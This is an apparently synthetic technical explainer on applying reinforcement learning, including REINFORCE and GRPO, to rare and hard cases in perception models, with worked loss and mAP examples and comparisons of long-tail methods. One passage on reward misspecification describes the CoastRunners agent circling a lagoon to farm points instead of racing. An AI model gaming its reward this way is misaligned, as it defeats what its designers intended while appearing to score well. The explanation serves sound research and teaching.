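# Reinforcement learning for hard and rare cases in supervised perception systems, and the design of its rewards

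## Perception models, difficult inputs and the basics of reinforcement learning

A perception model is a computer program that turns an image or other sensor input into labels, boxes, masks or a written description. Driver-assistance systems, for example, use them to find people and vehicles near a car. Most perception models learn by supervised learning, in which people annotate a large set of images by hand and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs resemble the annotations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers can combine the two, usually with supervised learning first, to improve results where supervised training does worst. The inputs that matter most here are rare inputs, which belong to a class or condition with few examples in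 the training data, and hard inputs, which the current model usually gets wrong, whether or not they are rare.

### Training on labels

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. It computes a probability for every class on its list, for instance 0.7 for "car", 0.2 for "van" and 0.1 for "truck". The human annotation is the ground truth for that image, although the annotator may have made a mistake. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotated class. If the annotation is "car", the loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36; if it is "van", the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Training changes the model's parameters, written θ, so that the average loss over the training set falls. This is the same as maximising the likelihood of the annotations:

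maximise Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its annotation.

A detector produces a longer output, a list of boxes that each have a class and a confidence. Many detectors use separate loss terms for the position of a box and for its class. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) instead wrote the whole list as a sequence of symbols. They divided each coordinate into 1,000 steps and, for each box, added one symbol for the class and one for the confidence. The formula above therefore applies to a detector without change.

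Because the loss is an average over examples, each class influences it roughly in proportion to its number of examples. A third-party summary of the driving dataset nuScenes, *data card nuScenes*, lists 493,322 boxes around cars, 503 around wheelchair users and 49 around ambulances. If a change to a model cut the loss on every wheelchair box from 3.0 to 0.5, the summed loss would fall by about 1,260. A change that cut the loss on every car box by only 0.01 would lower the sum by about 4,930, nearly four times as much. If the two changes required different values of the same parameters, minimising the average loss would favour the change that helps with cars.

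Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, measure this unevenness by the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. For the nuScenes counts it is about 10,000. They separate two effects of a high ratio. The model becomes biased towards the common classes, and the rare classes have too few examples to learn from even without that bias. Supervised remedies, such as sampling rare classes more often during training, mainly reduce the bias. The top entries in the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge all used this kind of sampling, according to *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset.

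### Scoring a detector

Scoring a detector requires deciding whether each predicted box matches a real object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. For example, a pedestrian's true box might be 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box might be the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The predicted box therefore counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

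Suppose now that this pedestrian is one of four in a street image, which also contains one wheelchair user. The detector returns five boxes, all with the class "pedestrian". Precision is the share of the returned boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of the real objects that some box matches. Going down the list from the most confident box, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, gives these values for the pedestrian class:

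| Confidence | What the box covers | Match | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | First pedestrian | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Second pedestrian | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | A figure on a poster | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Third pedestrian, shifted box (IoU 0.6) | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | First pedestrian again | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

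Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. For pedestrians, recall rises in three steps of 0.25, at precisions of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75, so the area is 0.25 × 2.75 ≈ 0.69. The detector found no wheelchair user, so the average precision for that class is 0. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over the classes, here (0.69 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.34. With a threshold of 0.75, the shifted box no longer matches, so the average precision for pedestrians drops to 0.50 and the mAP to 0.25. A real benchmark ranks the boxes from all its test images together, and the widely used protocol of the COCO dataset averages the result over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

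In this example, the single wheelchair user counts as much as the four pedestrians together. Zhang and colleagues recommend mAP for uneven test sets for this reason. However, mAP covers only the classes that the benchmark scores. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) assigns wheelchair users, pushchairs and ambulances to a "void" category in the detection challenge, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user without dropping in the ranking. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of pedestrians with mobility aids, describes the same gap in public datasets, which sort road users into broad groups such as pedestrians and cyclists, although people with mobility aids are more vulnerable than other road users.

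IoU also penalises position errors more heavily on small and thin objects. The 10-pixel error that gave an IoU of 0.6 on a 40-pixel box gives 0.09 on a box 12 pixels wide. When the nuScenes team tried IoU matching on their benchmark, the methods they compared scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, and the team chose to match by the distance between box centres instead.

### Four kinds of difficulty

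A low score on some group of images can have several causes, and further training helps with only some of them.

A model may fail to recognise a wheelchair user at a crossing even in a clear image, because the class is rare and the model has had little chance to learn what it looks like. More training fixes this kind of error if it includes enough different examples. The number of labelled boxes can overstate how varied a dataset's examples are. nuScenes annotators labelled two frames a second in 20-second scenes, so one person who stays in view throughout a scene yields 40 boxes, and the dataset's 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 people.

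An ordinary pedestrian in fog belongs to a common class but appears in a rare condition. The nuScenes data card lists only clear weather and rain, so a model trained only on nuScenes probably had few or no foggy images to learn from. Counting examples per class would not show this gap. Zhang and colleagues warn that images from different weather or times of day form separate distributions, each with its own mix of common and rare classes, and that methods built for class imbalance tend to fail on them. Training on foggy images can fix much of this problem. In very thick fog, though, the input may be ambiguous because the image contains no usable trace of the pedestrian.

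*Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an ambiguous image. A common labelling rule counts a person on a bicycle as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground and as a rider otherwise. When the person waits at a traffic light with the far leg out of view, the image does not show which label is correct, and careful annotators disagree. Training on this image alone cannot recover the missing fact. The model can learn to divide its probability between the two classes roughly as people do, and the designers can supply more evidence, for instance by following the person through a video.

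Schwirten and colleagues also tested what happens if one leaves ambiguous examples out of the training data. They took the question whether the object is a human being, with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and defined the ambiguity as

α = 1 − γ · 2 · |share of "yes" among the definite answers − ½|

where γ is the share of definite answers. If six annotators in ten answer yes, two no and two can't tell, α is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.6. Their dataset had no repeated annotations, so they estimated the answers with another model. They then trained one pedestrian detector on all the data and one without the instances at or above 0.65. The second detector had better precision and slightly lower recall. It did worse on heavily occluded people, because the cut had removed a disproportionate number of them. Some of the discarded examples were evidently hard but still informative,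 which argues against treating annotator disagreement as a simple mark of useless data.

The remaining difficulty is the wrong label, such as a van labelled as a car. *AutoVDC* (2025) found this mistake among 39 faulty annotations in a test set from KITTI, an older driving dataset. Wrong classes are much less common than objects with no label. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had four well-known datasets re-annotated, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. In KITTI they counted 22,710 missing boxes and 1,026 wrong classes. Most of the missing objects were small or uncertain, and many lay in regions that the original annotators had deliberately set aside. Among objects at least 40 pixels high with a confidence of 0.8 or more, 961 boxes were missing.

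An unlabelled pedestrian harms training because the training procedure treats that part of the image as background and lowers the probability the model gives to the correct answer. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) gives this as the reason for annotating every visible person. More training on a wrong label only teaches the model to reproduce it, so the label itself has to be corrected.

Wrong labels and hard inputs are difficult to tell apart because both produce a high loss. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) used high loss to search KITTI for label errors, and 47.5% of the proposals it checked were real label errors. When Penquitt and colleagues tested the same idea against their new annotations, precision was below 22% on all four datasets. Training examples selected as "difficult" by their loss are therefore likely to include both wrong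 labels and correctly labeled but hard inputs.

Label quality also affects test scores. Penquitt and colleagues scored RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, against both sets of annotations. Its average precision was 78.5 on the original labels and 27.3 on the new ones, partly because the two sets follow different rules about which objects count. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that accepts class names as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, presumably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects. The researchers describe the ranking of models as largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six to first.

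### Policy, reward and the REINFORCE gradient

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs for a given input. Sampling from the policy means drawing an output at random according to those probabilities, so the same image can give a slightly different box on each draw. The reward R(x, y) is a numerical score for output y on input x, and training adjusts the model to increase it. In perception, designers often compute the reward by comparing the output with the ground truth, for example by taking the IoU of the two boxes. Errors in the labels then cause errors in the reward. If an annotator labelled a van as a car, the correct answer "van" gets no reward.

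The aim is to raise the average reward over inputs and sampled outputs. For one input that average is Σ P(y | x; θ) R(x, y), summed over all possible outputs. Only P depends on the parameters, and the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. Substituting this gives the formula known as REINFORCE:

∇θ E[R(x, y)] = E[R(x, y) · ∇θ log P(y | x; θ)]

In practice, the algorithm samples an output, finds the parameter change that would make this output more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. Supervised training uses the same gradient of a log-probability, but always for the annotated output and with a weight of 1. The formula does not contain the derivative of the reward. Pinto and colleagues stress this because it lets designers use scores that have no useful derivative, such as a count of matched boxes.

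The plain formula gives noisy estimates. IoU is never negative, so every sampled box receives a push upwards or none at all, including the poor ones, and the better boxes pull ahead only over many samples. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline b, a comparison value that does not depend on the sampled output:

E[(R(x, y) − b) · ∇θ log P(y | x; θ)]

Subtracting the baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇θ log P over the policy's own samples is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by b. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Pinto and colleagues draw two outputs for each image and use the reward of one as the baseline for the other. If the sampled box has an IoU of 0.8 and the other box has 0.6, the advantage is +0.2. If the values are swapped, the advantage is −0.2, and the update makes the sampled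 box less likely.

They put supervised training first because they consider learning from reward alone "most likely unfeasible" for a detector that starts from random parameters. Such a detector has an enormous number of possible outputs, and almost all of them receive no reward.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) extends the comparison from one other output to a whole group. Researchers developed it for language models that solve mathematical problems. The older method PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect; GRPO does without the critic and takes its comparison value from the group. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, apply it to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, including box coordinates. For each input they sample eight outputs and compute the advantage of output i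 as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A smaller group of four answers can illustrate the arithmetic. The model is asked to box the person in the wheelchair, and the reward for each answer is its IoU. The last answer encloses a pedestrian standing nearby.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Squared | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.09 | +1.00 |
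| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.01 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.01 | +0.33 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1.67 |

The mean reward is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.36, so the standard deviation is √(0.36 / 4) = 0.3. Training makes the first three answers more likely, especially the first, and makes the box around the wrong person less likely.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate depends on the size of the group and on which standard deviation the programmer uses. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.35 and lowers the best answer's advantage from 1.00 to 0.87. Programmers also add a small constant to the denominator, because a group with identical rewards has a standard deviation of zero. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so the model learns nothing from an input on which every answer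 fails.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each input gets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With rewards of 0 or 1 and eight answers, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.0 if four of the eight are correct and about 2.6 if it is the only one. Some researchers regard this as a bias and drop the division. According to the textbook, this gives less weight to the rare success on a difficult input, which may be a valuable signal.

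The advantages enter the objective that training maximises, here in the form that Shen and colleagues use:

average over the group of { min[sᵢAᵢ, clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) }

The ratio sᵢ is the probability of output i under the current policy π, divided by its probability when the model produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio beyond a margin ε in the favoured direction, so that a single batch of samples does not change the policy too much.

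The last term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence it uses is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

summed over all outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. Suppose the starting model chooses equally often between a box with an IoU of 0.8 and one with 0.6, and training shifts the odds to 90:10. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. With the coefficient β at 0.04, the charge is about 0.015. The expected IoU has meanwhile risen from 0.70 to 0.78, so in a simple objective of reward minus penalty the shift would still be worthwhile.

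GRPO puts this penalty directly in the training objective rather than in the reward, as *Part I* (2025) explains. The penalty is optional. Shen and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.04 for requests that call for a single box and to 0 for detection with many boxes, so in the second case nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Misspecification, over-optimisation and reward hacking

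All these methods increase the reward as the designers wrote it, which may differ from the intended objective, the result the designers want. The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a standard example. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on the game's score because they assumed a high score would mean finishing the race well. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

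Three terms describe different parts of such a case:

- Reward misspecification is the mismatch between a score that counts targets and the aim of finishing the race, and it exists before any training begins.
- Over-optimisation is training the agent past the point at which a higher score still goes with better racing.
- Reward hacking is the circling in the lagoon, behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting the mismatch.

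## When supervised methods are enough

Reinforcement learning adds a reward that may differ from the intended objective, so it makes sense to try simpler remedies first. Most adjust a classifier's training, or its final decision, for the number of examples in each class. On benchmarks with many rare classes, they recover much of the lost accuracy but usually reduce accuracy somewhat on the common classes. From 2019 onwards, some researchers used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. When the images are independent of one another, however, their reward leads to the same decisions as one of the simpler corrections.

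### Changing how much each example counts

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns the image into a list of numbers, the features, and the last layer (the classifier in the narrow sense) combines the features into one score per class. This score is the logit z_k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven class sizes affect the last layer at the start of training. It assumes that all classes begin with equal probability and all features with the same positive value. The first update to the weights of class c is then proportional to K·n_c − N, where K is the number of classes, n_c the number of images in class c and N the total number of images. ImageNet-LT, a version of the ImageNet photo collection with uneven class sizes, has 1,000 classes and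 115,846 training images. The expression is about +1,164,000 for its largest class, which has 1,280 images, and about −111,000 for its smallest, which has 5. The first update therefore raises the score of the largest class and lowers that of the smallest, whatever the image shows.

Resampling counters this by drawing every class equally often. In nuScenes, each wheelchair box would then appear about 980 times as often as each car box. The repetition adds no new wheelchair users, and the model may memorise the few it has. The opposite method, discarding images of common classes, wastes data. Balanced sampling can also harm the backbone. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which it improved the features only when the images were closely related in meaning to their labels. Otherwise, uniform sampling worked better.

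A class-weighted loss leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss of each example by a weight:

−w_y · ln p_y, with w_y = N / (K·n_y)

where y is the annotated class. Averaged over many batches, this gives the same gradient as balanced sampling. It also multiplies the effect of a wrong label in a rare class. A milder version, Class-Balanced Loss, treats additional examples of a class as partly redundant, so the weights differ less between classes.

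Focal loss puts the weight on hard inputs, regardless of class:

−(1 − p_y)^γ · ln p_y

With the common setting γ = 2, focal loss keeps 1% of the ordinary loss when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 64% when it gives a probability of 0.2. The harder example's ordinary loss is about 15 times the easier one's, and focal loss raises that ratio to nearly 1,000. Researchers designed focal loss for detectors, where easy background regions vastly outnumber objects. It suits rare classes less well because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, common classes contain many hard images too. It also emphasises mislabelled examples, which tend to have a high loss.

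### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment corrects the model's preference for common classes directly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given image x is proportional to p(x | k) · π_k, where π_k is the share of class k in the training data. Dividing by π_k removes the influence of class size:

choose the k with the largest p(k | x) / π_k, which is the k with the largest z_k − ln π_k

This version needs no further training. Multiplying ln π_k by a coefficient τ can strengthen or weaken the correction. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) used the method on a dataset whose largest class had 6,472 images and whose smallest had 5.

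Suppose a rare class makes up 1% of the training data and a common class the other 99%. For some image, the model gives the rare class a probability of 0.05. Dividing each class's probability by its share of the data gives adjusted scores of 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 for the rare class and 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96 for the common one, so the image is labeled as rare. The same happens whenever the rare class's probability is above 0.01. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 19 out of 20 images like this one belong to the common class, so the rule labels one image correctly and mislabels the other 19.

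Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. Logit adjustment minimises the average of the per-class error rates, which counts both classes equally. If the classes occur in use with different shares q_k, the adjusted score becomes z_k + ln(q_k / π_k). If those shares match the training data, the correction is zero, and choosing the most probable class gives the fewest errors overall.

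The derivation also relies on assumptions that are harder to meet for rare classes. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that the model should be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a class a probability of 0.05 on each of many images, about 5% of those images should belong to that class. According to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), the method also assumes that images of a class look alike in training and in use, and a handful of training images may not represent a rare class well enough. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend the correction when designers know the class frequencies of the training data and warn that it tends to fail otherwise.

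Designers can also build the correction into training. Balanced Softmax uses the loss

−ln [ π_y · exp(z_y) / Σⱼ π_j · exp(z_j) ]

and drops the π terms when the model is in use. During training, the added terms already account for the class sizes, so the network does not need to express them in its logits. Zhu and colleagues study a variant with an adjustable exponent, π_k^β. Setting β to 1 gives Balanced Softmax, which theory supports for unlimited data, and a larger β favours rare classes more strongly.

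### Retraining only the classifier

A backbone may produce features that separate a rare class well while the last layer still favours common classes. Classifier retraining (cRT) therefore freezes the backbone and retrains only the last layer, using class-balanced batches.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, combined classifier retraining with Balanced Softmax. They trained the whole network with that loss, then froze the backbone and trained the last layer for 40 more epochs, mostly on batches of 16 classes with 8 images each. On ImageNet-LT, the second stage updated about 2 million parameters and took 2.8 hours on one graphics card. On their two large datasets, it took 7–9% as long as the first stage. The retraining does not change how fast the finished model runs.

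The second stage keeps the π terms in the loss even though the batches are already balanced. With an ideal fit, this corrects for class size twice, so it should favour rare classes more than ordinary logit adjustment does.

### How far the cheap methods get

Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet-LT. They divided the classes into Many (more than 100 training images), Medium (20 to 100) and Few (under 20). The figures are average recall per class on a balanced test set, in percent:

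| Method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 66.0 | 38.1 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
| Focal loss | 64.9 | 36.5 | 8.2 | 43.6 |
| Classifier retraining | 61.9 | 45.9 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| Logit adjustment after training | 61.4 | 47.6 | 28.2 | 50.3 |
| Balanced Softmax | 62.1 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| The same with tuned β | 61.1 | 49.2 | 32.9 | 51.6 |
| Balanced Softmax with contrastive learning (ProCo) | 66.4 | 54.8 | 37.2 | 56.9 |

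Subtracting ln π_k from a trained model's logits more than tripled recall on the Few classes but lowered it by 4.6 points on the Many classes. Focal loss did slightly worse than ordinary training in every group. Contrastive learning trains the backbone to give images of the same class similar features. Combined with Balanced Softmax, it beat ordinary softmax by 28 points on the Few classes without doing worse on the Many classes, which suggests that better features can ease the trade-off between common and rare classes.

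*Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning* (Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues, 2026) lists results for class weighting, which the comparison above omits, on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small images in 100 classes. At an imbalance ratio of 100, overall accuracy was 38.4% with ordinary training, 38.4% with focal loss, 39.6% with Class-Balanced Loss and 45.0% with Balanced Softmax. The paper's own method weights each example by both class frequency and confidence. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, it raised accuracy on the Few classes from 57.2% to 58.1%. The gain is small, and the paper's tables give two different figures for the method's overall accuracy on iNaturalist, 64.9% and 62.9%.

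Tuning β also brings only a modest benefit. On Places-LT, a dataset of scene photographs, Zhu and colleagues found that raising β from 1.1 to 1.6 increased recall on the Few classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and reduced it on the Many classes from 35.5% to 31.2%. The average was highest at 1.3, the value they selected. They appear to have chosen it using the test images, which would somewhat inflate the tuned version's results.

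Terven and colleagues' second stage moved further in the same direction:

| Training | ImageNet-LT: Many | Medium | Few | All | Places-LT: Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 68.8 | 47.0 | 22.4 | 46.0 | 39.2 | 18.5 | 6.6 | 21.4 |
| Balanced Softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Balanced Softmax, then classifier retraining | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

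Overall accuracy in this table is the unweighted mean of the three groups' accuracies, so each group seems to contain a third of the classes. "Few" therefore covers more classes than in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, so the Few columns of the two tables are not comparable. In this table, retraining the last layer raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on the Few classes and lowered it by 9 to 11 on the Many classes. On ImageNet-LT, it lowered overall accuracy.

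Terven and colleagues also tried a more elaborate second stage, which added artificial training points near the boundary between each class and its strongest competitor. On CIFAR-100-LT, this reduced accuracy on the Few classes from 25.1% to 20.7%. They suspect that the strongest competitor of a rare class is usually a common one, so the artificial points lay too close to the common class. They recommend comparing any complex method for rare classes with classifier retraining from the same starting model before proposing it, advice that applies equally to reinforcement learning.

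How far supervised methods close the gap between common and rare classes depends on the data. On iNaturalist, Balanced Softmax removed the gap, with recall of 69.3% on the Many classes and 69.6% on the Few, compared with 75.3% and 60.0% under ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues also cropped objects from the detection dataset LVIS, where the largest class had 50,550 times as many examples as the smallest. On these crops, recall on the Few classes rose only from 0.3% to 2.4%, and to 3.3% with a tuned β.

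Their figures for Places-LT help to explain such failures. At β = 1.3, the model recognised 85% of the training images in the Few classes but only 25% of the test images, which means it had overfitted. Putting still more weight on the same images, through a loss or a reward, is unlikely to close that gap. Collecting more varied images is more promising.

All these results concern classification. Correcting the class scores does not repair a detector's missing or badly placed boxes.

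### Classification as reinforcement learning

Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, treated a two-class problem as a guessing game. The agent sees one training example at a time and names its class. The reward is larger for the rare class:

- +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one on a rare example;
- +λ for a correct answer and −λ for a wrong one on a common example.

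They set λ to the number of rare examples divided by the number of common ones. With 100 rare and 10,000 common images, λ is 0.01. They tried values from 0.05 to 20 times this ratio, and the ratio itself worked best.

They trained the agent by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward Q(x, k) of giving answer k to example x. Rewards further in the future count less, by a discount factor γ per step. The training target is

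reward + γ · (highest Q-value for the next example)

or the reward alone if the episode ends at that step. An episode goes through the shuffled training set and ends when the agent has classified every example, or earlier if it misclassifies a rare one. Lin and colleagues set γ to 0.1.

The experiments compared the Q-network with other methods on film reviews and three image datasets, in 23 settings with artificially reduced rare classes. The Q-network had the highest G-mean, the square root of the product of the recalls on the two classes, in 22 settings. On the reviews, it led the next-best method by 0.08 to 0.12. On images, its average lead over threshold adjustment, which corrects an ordinary classifier's decision for class frequency, was only 0.011 across 20 settings. In one of these, with 50 images of cars and 10,000 of animals, threshold adjustment scored 0.901 and the Q-network 0.890.

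Even these small margins may not come from the treatment of rare classes. When Lin and colleagues trained on balanced image data, the Q-network still beat the ordinary network by 0.001 to 0.006. The Q-network also received about 120,000 updates, while the ordinary network received at most about 14,000 in the setting with 50 car images, given batches of 64 and no more than 100 passes through the data.

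*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues, 2022) extends the reward to any number of classes. An example of class k earns +λ_k for a correct answer and −λ_k for a wrong one, with λ_k proportional to 1/n_k, where n_k is the number of examples in the class. The study used hospital records instead of images. In a task with five kinds of acute illness, the method had a mean G-mean of 0.834, compared with 0.830 for class-weighted XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees.

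They also screened emergency patients for COVID-19 at four groups of hospitals. Their reinforcement learning model had the best G-mean at three of them, but its AUROC was below that of an ordinary neural network at all four (0.861 against 0.877 at the first, for example). The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen infected patient above a randomly chosen uninfected one, so it does not depend on a decision threshold. The reinforcement learning model therefore ranked patients slightly less well, and its better G-mean reflects a different balance between missed cases and false alarms.

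### Why the reward gives the same decisions

When the agent's answer has no effect on the next example, the best answer is the one with the highest expected reward for the current example. If the agent answers k, it gains λ_k with probability p(k | x). If the true class is some other class j, it loses λ_j. The expected reward is

λ_k · p(k | x) − Σ_{j≠k} λ_j · p(j | x) = 2λ_k · p(k | x) − Σⱼ λ_j · p(j | x)

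The last sum runs over all classes and is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the class with the largest λ_k · p(k | x). This is cost-sensitive classification, with λ_k as the penalty for an error on class k. If λ_k is proportional to 1/π_k, the best answer is the class with the largest p(k | x) / π_k, as in logit adjustment with τ = 1.

In the earlier example with a 1% class, λ is 1 for the rare class and 1/99 ≈ 0.010 for the common one. If the probability of the rare class is 0.05, answering "rare" has an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.010 ≈ +0.04, and answering "common" has an expected reward of about −0.04. The agent should choose the rare class, as logit adjustment does.

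Ending the episode after an error on a rare example makes the examples slightly dependent on each other. Yang and colleagues say they needed this rule because the agent's answer would otherwise not affect what follows. But the rule has very little effect on the best decision. With one rare example per 100 common ones and γ = 0.1, even a perfect agent loses only about 0.002 in discounted future reward when an episode ends, whereas the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer on a rare example is 2.

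Lin and colleagues suggest that ending episodes early also makes the stored training examples less imbalanced. But with 50 rare images among 10,050, an agent that missed every rare image would still process about 197 images per episode, one of them rare. That is barely more balanced than the dataset itself, where one image in 201 is rare.

The two approaches can still produce different models, because they use different losses and process the data in a different order. But the reward contains no information beyond the labels and the class counts. Since the designers know each label, they can also compute the reward for every possible answer without sampling answers from the model.

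### When reinforcement learning is worth its cost

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when there are too many possible outputs to list and score. A classifier with 1,000 classes has only 1,000 possible answers per image. But if each of a box's four coordinates can take 1,000 values, there are 10¹² possibilities for a single box, and a detector returns a list of boxes.

Four features of a task favour reinforcement learning, each with costs of its own:

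| Feature of the task | Why reinforcement learning can help | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The score has no useful derivative, such as mAP | REINFORCE does not need one | Noisy gradients, and more tuning of the baseline and learning rate |
| The output is a set or a sequence | The reward can judge the whole output, including duplicate or missing boxes | Several complete outputs for each input |
| The model makes choices in steps, such as where to zoom in before naming an object | An early choice changes what the model sees next, and the training data may not say which choice was best | Many samples, because one final reward has to guide several choices |
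| Labels are few, but a program can check an output | The checker can score outputs on unlabelled images | Wrong outputs that pass the check also earn the reward, so designers have to look for them |

If a task has none of these features and the model merely favours common classes, logit adjustment is the natural first method to try, since designers can test it on an existing model without retraining. The next is retraining the classifier, which takes little compute. If the model still fails on new examples of a class with only a few training images, designers need more varied data.

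## Using reinforcement learning to choose training data and where to look

Annotators can label only some of the available images, and a simulator can render only some of the possible scenes, so designers who need more varied data have to choose which images to label or scenes to render. Reinforcement learning can train a controller, a policy separate from the perception model, to make these choices. The controller receives information (the state), makes a choice (the action) and gets a reward for the result. A similar policy can choose which part of an image to examine more closely.

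| Task | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out harmful examples | A training example and its label | Use the example or leave it out | Lower loss on validation data |
| Choose what to label | The current model's predictions, and features of the unlabelled regions | Request labels for certain regions | Rise in mean IoU on held-out images |
| Set a simulator | None; each round starts from the same position | Frequency of cars, length of road, weather | Validation score of a model trained on the rendered images |
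| Search for failures | The disturbances applied so far | The next disturbance | Higher for likelier disturbances, with a penalty if no failure occurs |
| Crop an image | A low-resolution image and a question | Answer, or request a crop | Correct answer, with extra terms for useful and small crops |

The experiments on the first four tasks date from 2018 to 2022. They show how to build such controllers, but they use old perception models. The cropping policies date from 2025.

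### Leaving out harmful examples

Selecting training examples by their loss mixes wrong labels with hard inputs. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*, judge an example by a different criterion: whether training on it improves the model on a small, clean validation set. Their controller takes an example with its label and outputs a probability w of using it. Each round has four steps:

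1. The controller computes w for a batch of 2,000 training examples, and a random draw includes each example with its own probability.
2. The perception model trains on the included examples for 200 small steps.
3. The algorithm measures the model's validation loss and compares it with a moving average of earlier losses.
4. If the loss is below that average, a REINFORCE update raises w for the included examples and lowers it for the others. If the loss is above the average, the update does the opposite.

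It is impossible to tell from one round which of the 2,000 examples helped. If the average loss is 1.00 and the new loss is 0.95, a van mislabeled "car" in the batch also gets a higher w. Its probability falls only over many rounds, because batches with many such errors lead to slightly higher losses on average.

In one experiment, Yoon and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the training images in CIFAR-100 and kept 1,000 correctly labelled images for validation. Ordinary training reached 50.7% accuracy, and fine-tuning that model on those 1,000 images raised it to 54.5%. Learning to Reweight, which uses the same validation images to weight the training examples by gradient descent, reached 61.3%. The controller reached 66.6%, compared with 74.6% for a model trained only on the correctly labelled 60%. In a second experiment, all the wrong labels named the same class, and the controller's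 lead over Learning to Reweight shrank to 1.5 points.

The method also helped when the training and test images came from different sources. For a model trained on skin lesion pictures from a search engine and tested on the medical collection HAM10000, it raised accuracy from 29.6% to 44.8%.

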